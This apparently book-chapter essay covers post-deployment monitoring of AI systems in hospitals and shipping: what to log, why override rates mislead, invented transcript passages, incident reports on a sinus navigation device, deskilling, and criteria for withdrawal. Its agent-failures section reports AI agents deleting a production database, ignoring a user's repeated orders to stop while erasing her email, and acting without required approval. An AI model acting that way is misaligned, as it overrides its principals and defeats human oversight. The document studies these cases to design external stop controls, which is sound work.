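A test before deployment covers only the errors its designers thought to include. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) notes that conventional software testing misses many of the errors that technology causes in hospitals, because they often appear only under real conditions. A hospital or shipping company therefore has to keep looking for minor errors after a system goes into use, and keep records good enough to reveal them before anyone is harmed.

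### What to record

Investigators could work out to the minute when the fault on the *Royal Majesty* occurred because a device on board had logged the GPS's course and speed. An AI system needs a fuller log, and the table shows what one might contain for the 22:00 score in the invented ward example.

| Item | Entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Breathing rate 20, from a 15-second count at 21:54 | A doubtful or outdated reading |
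| Output | 4 | An error, once someone knows the right score |
| Model version | 3.2, installed on 1 May | Errors that began with an update |
| What the screen displayed | "Low risk" on green, no number | Information the nurse never had |
| First decision | None: the nurse did not open the chart | Whether anyone checked |
| Final decision | Next check at 04:00 | What the output led to |
| Outcome | Sepsis, intensive care | Harm, or an error that did none |

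If the log recorded only outputs, a reviewer would see a score of 4 and a patient who later got worse. Some patients with a correct score of 4 also get worse, so this would not be enough to identify an error. The input entry gives the reviewer a reason to suspect the breathing rate, and the display entry shows why the nurse did not suspect it.

The log's input entry should also name the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that assessed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells from scanner images and from smartphone photographs. It ranked a positive slide above a negative one about 98 per cent of the time with the scanner images, but only about 90 per cent with the photographs. A laboratory that changed its camera could therefore lose accuracy without any change to the model, and staff could not identify the cause from a log that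 omitted the camera's name.

In a test, nurses can give a first judgement before every score, but few wards could ask for this. A ward could instead ask before one score in 50 and, for the rest, record whether the nurse opened the chart.

Outcomes can be a misleading measure of a system's accuracy because people act on its output. Suppose ten alerts correctly warn that patients will get worse without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in six cases. If the log records only whether patients got worse, those six alerts will look false. The log also has to include the treatment.

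A simple program can search the log every morning for patients whose score rose by 3 or more between checks, and for scores that would have been different if staff had entered a late reading on time. Most of these patients will simply have become more ill, but the search can also find wrong scores in patients who recovered, which incident reports tend to leave out.

### What a falling override rate means

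The override rate is the share of outputs that operators reject or change. It is easy to measure, and managers may welcome a fall as a sign that the model is improving. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model produces 4,000 scores a week, and the developer installs a new version in the second week. Nurses override 120 scores in the first week, 104 in the second, 80 in the third and 60 in the fourth, so the rate halves from 3 to 1.5 per cent. The table shows two ways the fourth week's rate could arise.

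| | Week 1 | Week 4, if the model improved | Week 4, if nurses check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 80 | 32 | 80 |
| Wrong scores that nurses correct | 64 | 26 | 32 |
| Right scores that nurses override | 56 | 34 | 28 |
| All overrides | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong scores that get through | 16 | 6 | 48 |

The override rate is the same whether the number of errors that get through falls by more than half or triples. Reviewing the 60 overrides would not show which has happened, because the errors that nurses missed are among the 3,940 scores they accepted.

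A random sample of all the scores can show whether the model has improved or nurses are checking less. The hospital picks 500 of the week's scores at random, and soon after each one a second nurse repeats the observations without seeing the score or the first nurse's decision. If the model has improved, the sample should contain about 4 wrong scores, with about 1 left uncorrected. If nurses are checking less, it should contain about 10, with about 6 left uncorrected. Three or more uncorrected errors would be strong evidence of less checking, since this would happen about 94 per cent of the time if nurses were checking less and about 4 per cent of the time if the model had improved.

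Suppose the sample contains 11 wrong scores, and nurses corrected 4 of them. The model's error rate is then 2.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9), so the new version has probably not reduced it to 0.8 per cent. The catch rate is 36 per cent, and its whole confidence interval (11 to 69 per cent) is below the first week's 80 per cent. The hospital should check workload and the display before it credits the update with fewer errors.

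At three minutes each, the repeated observations take 25 hours. Recalculating the scores from the charts would be quicker, but it would repeat any miscounted breathing rate. The override rate may also have fallen because the ward had fewer borderline patients, or because nurses started to call the doctor directly without recording that they disagreed with the score.

### Notes without a recording

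A check of this kind needs something to compare the output with, but AI tools that write up medical consultations can delete the recordings they work from. Suppose a tool adds "stopped taking warfarin last week" to a note, although nobody said so. The sentence reads as fluently as the rest, and the doctor signs the note after seeing ten more patients. Warfarin prevents blood clots, so a colleague who relies on the note might prescribe it again, or add a second drug, when the patient is still taking it. A reviewer could quickly find the error by checking the recording, but if it has been deleted, the only evidence is what the doctor and patient remember.

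Speech-recognition software sometimes invents passages. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38 per cent of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as ill or elderly patients may. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company whose medical note-taking tool was based on Whisper, deleted the original audio for "data safety reasons".

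The tests took place in 2023, and newer software probably produces fewer invented passages. The figure also covers only transcription. A tool that summarises the transcript can add further errors or leave things out. Patients have also found wrong drug names in NHS notes, which are another kind of error. A hospital therefore needs to measure the current error rate in its own clinics, with their accents, background noise and microphones. If 1 note in 100 contains an invented passage, reviewers who compared 300 notes with their recordings would find about 3. Without the recordings, they would find only inventions that contradict something else in the record.

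Deleting the audio protects patients, because a stolen recording could expose what they told their doctor. But a hospital can limit this risk without losing all the evidence. It could keep each recording until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had two weeks to read it, and then keep only a random 5 per cent for review. Before buying the system, it should ask the supplier how long the audio is kept, who can listen to it, and whether each sentence in the note links to the matching part of the recording.

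### Reports on a sinus surgery system

Even a large number of incident reports may not show whether AI caused harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The device had been on sale for about three years when its supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. By then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

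At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and the injuries.

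Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used the device 1,000 times a year before the change and 10,000 times a year afterwards, the rate would have barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.5 reports per 1,000 operations. If use had only doubled, the rate would have risen to 12.5. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored.

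FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using such reports to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody has to verify that the device caused the event. The machine learning was used specifically to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. A wrong instrument position could come from that function, from other software, or from the tracking hardware.

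Two recalls show that other parts can be at fault. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers that the system could show the tip of one kind of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and does not mention AI. A second recall, in October 2025, covered 1,198 instrument adapters. According to RegDataLab (2025), the system might not meet its specified accuracy when hospitals combined certain revisions of the adapter and the patient tracker. Neither recall obviously explains the strokes, which followed operations that used a balloon.

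A hospital could learn more from its own log than from the national reports if the log included the software version, every component's revision, the instrument used and its position on the screen. Before each operation, the surgeon could touch a known landmark with the instrument and record the difference between its true and displayed positions. A growing difference would reveal the error before anyone was hurt, and staff could use the recorded versions to narrow down the cause.

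A similar dispute over heart monitors shows why the log should record the model's output separately from what was displayed. In at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems. A doctor who never sees an abnormal rhythm cannot tell whether the model missed it or the display failed to show it, and the two faults need different repairs.

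### Whether staff can still work without the AI

Monitoring also has to cover the people who use the system, because they take over when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the video of the bowel. It covers only examinations done without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. It measures the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

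Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4 per cent) done without it afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall is real, about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 examined without the software would learn that they had an adenoma.

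The study was observational, and Sánchez notes that a trend over time, the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even very skilled doctors were affected. The difference could also be due to chance, because a centre that does unusually well in one three-month period will tend to do less well in the next, with or without AI.

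Later evidence is mixed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial that measured the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, the same measure Norway's national registry uses. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls research on loss of skill inconsistent, citing the observational study and a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss.

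A hospital can watch for the problem by switching the software off for a random share of examinations and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced. It needs to pool the results across the department because chance could easily explain a change in one doctor's results. In 40 unassisted examinations, a doctor would find adenomas in about 11 patients at the earlier Polish rate and 9 at the later one. The share of examinations without the software should be small because, if the software helps, some patients may miss a diagnosis while it is off. A ward could have new nurses calculate some scores by hand, with less risk to patients.

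### Errors that pass into later steps

Software that carries out several steps by itself gives people fewer chances to notice an error. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified how such systems, known as AI agents, fail the people who use or encounter them. They began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for product names, the tag "agentic" and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no breakdown between an agent and people.

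The remaining 695 incidents fell into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 453 of them, a person took part in each of the system's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system took the lead. The search missed some relevant cases, since a random sample of 280 rejected records contained 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the 2,775 rejected records would include about 230 relevant cases.

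In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people. In one, an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a security check backwards, so it admitted the people it was meant to block. Nothing in the publishing process caught the fault, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

On a ward, the wrong score of 4 could spread in a similar way. Bed-planning software might use it to move the patient further from the nurses' station, and another program might write "stable, low risk" in the handover note. The night doctor would find three records that agree, though all come from one miscounted breathing rate. Each program should therefore store a link to the output it relied on, so that when a nurse corrects the score, the hospital can find and correct everything that followed from it.

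In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but people had no real opportunity to stop it, and the system was in the lead in 54 of these. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, people tried and failed to intervene or hand over control. One user saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

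Wang and colleagues observe that an agent receives an instruction not to do something through the same channel as every other instruction, so it may weigh that instruction against the rest. A stop control should therefore work outside the model, for example by cutting off its access to the patient record or the rudder. Staff should test the control every month and log how long it takes to work. They should also log who approved each action, because an approval step can fail unnoticed. At Amazon, an agent that had inherited an engineer's access rights made a change without the required approval from two people, which took a service offline for about 13 hours.

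The counts do not measure how common each failure is, because the collections contain only publicly reported cases. Undetected errors are especially likely to be missing, since an error must be detected before it can be reported. Few of the examples come from hospitals or ships, so they are more useful as scenarios for a hazard analysis than as estimates of risk.

### Near misses and service data at sea

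Shipping companies can learn from near misses. In August 2026, Singapore's National Maritime Safety at Sea Council and the Singapore Shipping Association launched a confidential online channel for reporting them (Xinhua, *Singapore launches maritime safety initiatives*, 2026). Lim (2026), in *New confidential channel for reporting near-miss incidents in Singapore port waters*, gives the example of vessels passing dangerously close to each other and says the aim is to identify trends before they lead to serious accidents. The port authority also agreed to test autonomous and remote operations with the company Ocean Infinity. Reports from before those tests could provide a baseline, especially if the form records whether an automated system was in use.

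AI lookout systems provide another kind of record, since they monitor traffic continuously and can store every close pass. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, from September 2026, describes how the shipping company Seaspan extended one such system, Orca AI, from small trials to 100 ships. Managers analysed how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure and gave their captains feedback. They reportedly saw immediate safety improvements, and used the data to discuss risky patterns with local pilots.

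This evidence of benefit comes from Torsten Pedersen, who led the system's introduction at Seaspan and now manages ships for CMA CGM, and from the chief executive of Orca AI. The article gives no figures and no comparison with similar ships that lacked the system. The feedback may have helped more than the lookout function. Even a considerable improvement can be hard to prove. If there were 40 close passes in 2,000 arrivals before the introduction and 28 in 2,000 afterwards, the fall of 30 per cent could still be due to chance.

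| | Near-miss reports | Lookout system's data |
|---|---|---|
| What gets recorded | What someone noticed and chose to report | What the sensors detected |
| Number of voyages without incident | Usually unknown | Known |
| A boat that the AI missed | Appears if a person saw it | May leave no trace |
| An officer who misread the display | Appears if the officer admits it | Usually absent |
| What a rise may mean | More danger, or more willingness to report | More danger, busier waters, or more sensitive sensors |

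A company should combine near-miss reports with the lookout system's logs. After each report, it could save the log from ten minutes before the event to ten minutes after. If officers report 12 close passes and the log contains no sign of the other vessel in 4 of them, the company has found a blind spot that neither record would have revealed alone. It can then check whether those 4 vessels were all small fibreglass boats or all passed at night.

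### When to restrict or withdraw a system

Before a system goes into use, an organisation should decide what would lead it to restrict or withdraw the system. After months of apparently smooth operation, managers may explain away a bad result. The following criteria would suit the invented ward, and a shipping company could adapt them.

| What the records show | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical failure in which the output or display may have played a part | Suspend the function involved until investigators can explain the event |
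| More missed errors in the sample than the agreed limit allows | Return to the old schedule of checks |
| A new model version that nobody has tested with staff | Return to the previous version |
| New equipment or patients outside the tested range | Switch the system off for those cases |
| A stop control that fails when staff try it | Suspend automatic actions until it works |
| Missing inputs, versions or displays in the log | Allow no new uses until the log is complete |
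| Worse unassisted work than before the introduction | Restore regular practice and keep more staff available |

The limit on missed errors has to suit the size of the sample. The ward accepts at most 1 uncaught score per 1,000 that is too low for a patient who needs urgent care, and would have 4 per 1,000 if nurses caught none. A random sample of 300 scores would therefore contain an average of 0.3 missed errors at the limit and 1.2 if nurses caught none, a difference too small to act on. If all of these errors occur among the tenth of patients who score 3 or 4, however, a sample of 300 from that group would contain an average of 3 and 12 respectively. If the ward restricts the system when it finds 7 or more missed errors in this sample, it will do so by mistake about 3 per cent of the time and will detect a complete failure of checking about 95 per cent of the time. It still needs a smaller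 sample of the other scores, in case errors occur there too.

A restriction can often be narrow. In the 2023 recall, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using one kind of curette with the navigation system until they had installed corrected software, so surgeons could keep using the system with other instruments. A hospital can limit a restriction in this way only if it can switch the system off for a single function, patient group or version, so it should require this ability in the contract.

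Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. If it helps nurses find 5 patients per 1,000 whom they would otherwise miss, and a new fault makes them miss 1, switching it off would leave 4 more patients per 1,000 without timely care. It would be better to keep the alerts and stop using low scores to lengthen the time between checks. If the hospital does not know which effect is larger, it should go back to the old schedule while it finds out. There is less time to compare these effects when a system steers a ship or doses a drug, because it can cause harm before the comparison is finished.

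Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch the system off without asking a manager or the supplier. Before it is switched on again, the cause of the problem should be found and corrected, and the system should be tested again with the staff who use it. The ward also needs paper charts, nurses who can calculate the score and enough people to do the extra checks, so that it can work without the system on the night it is switched off.
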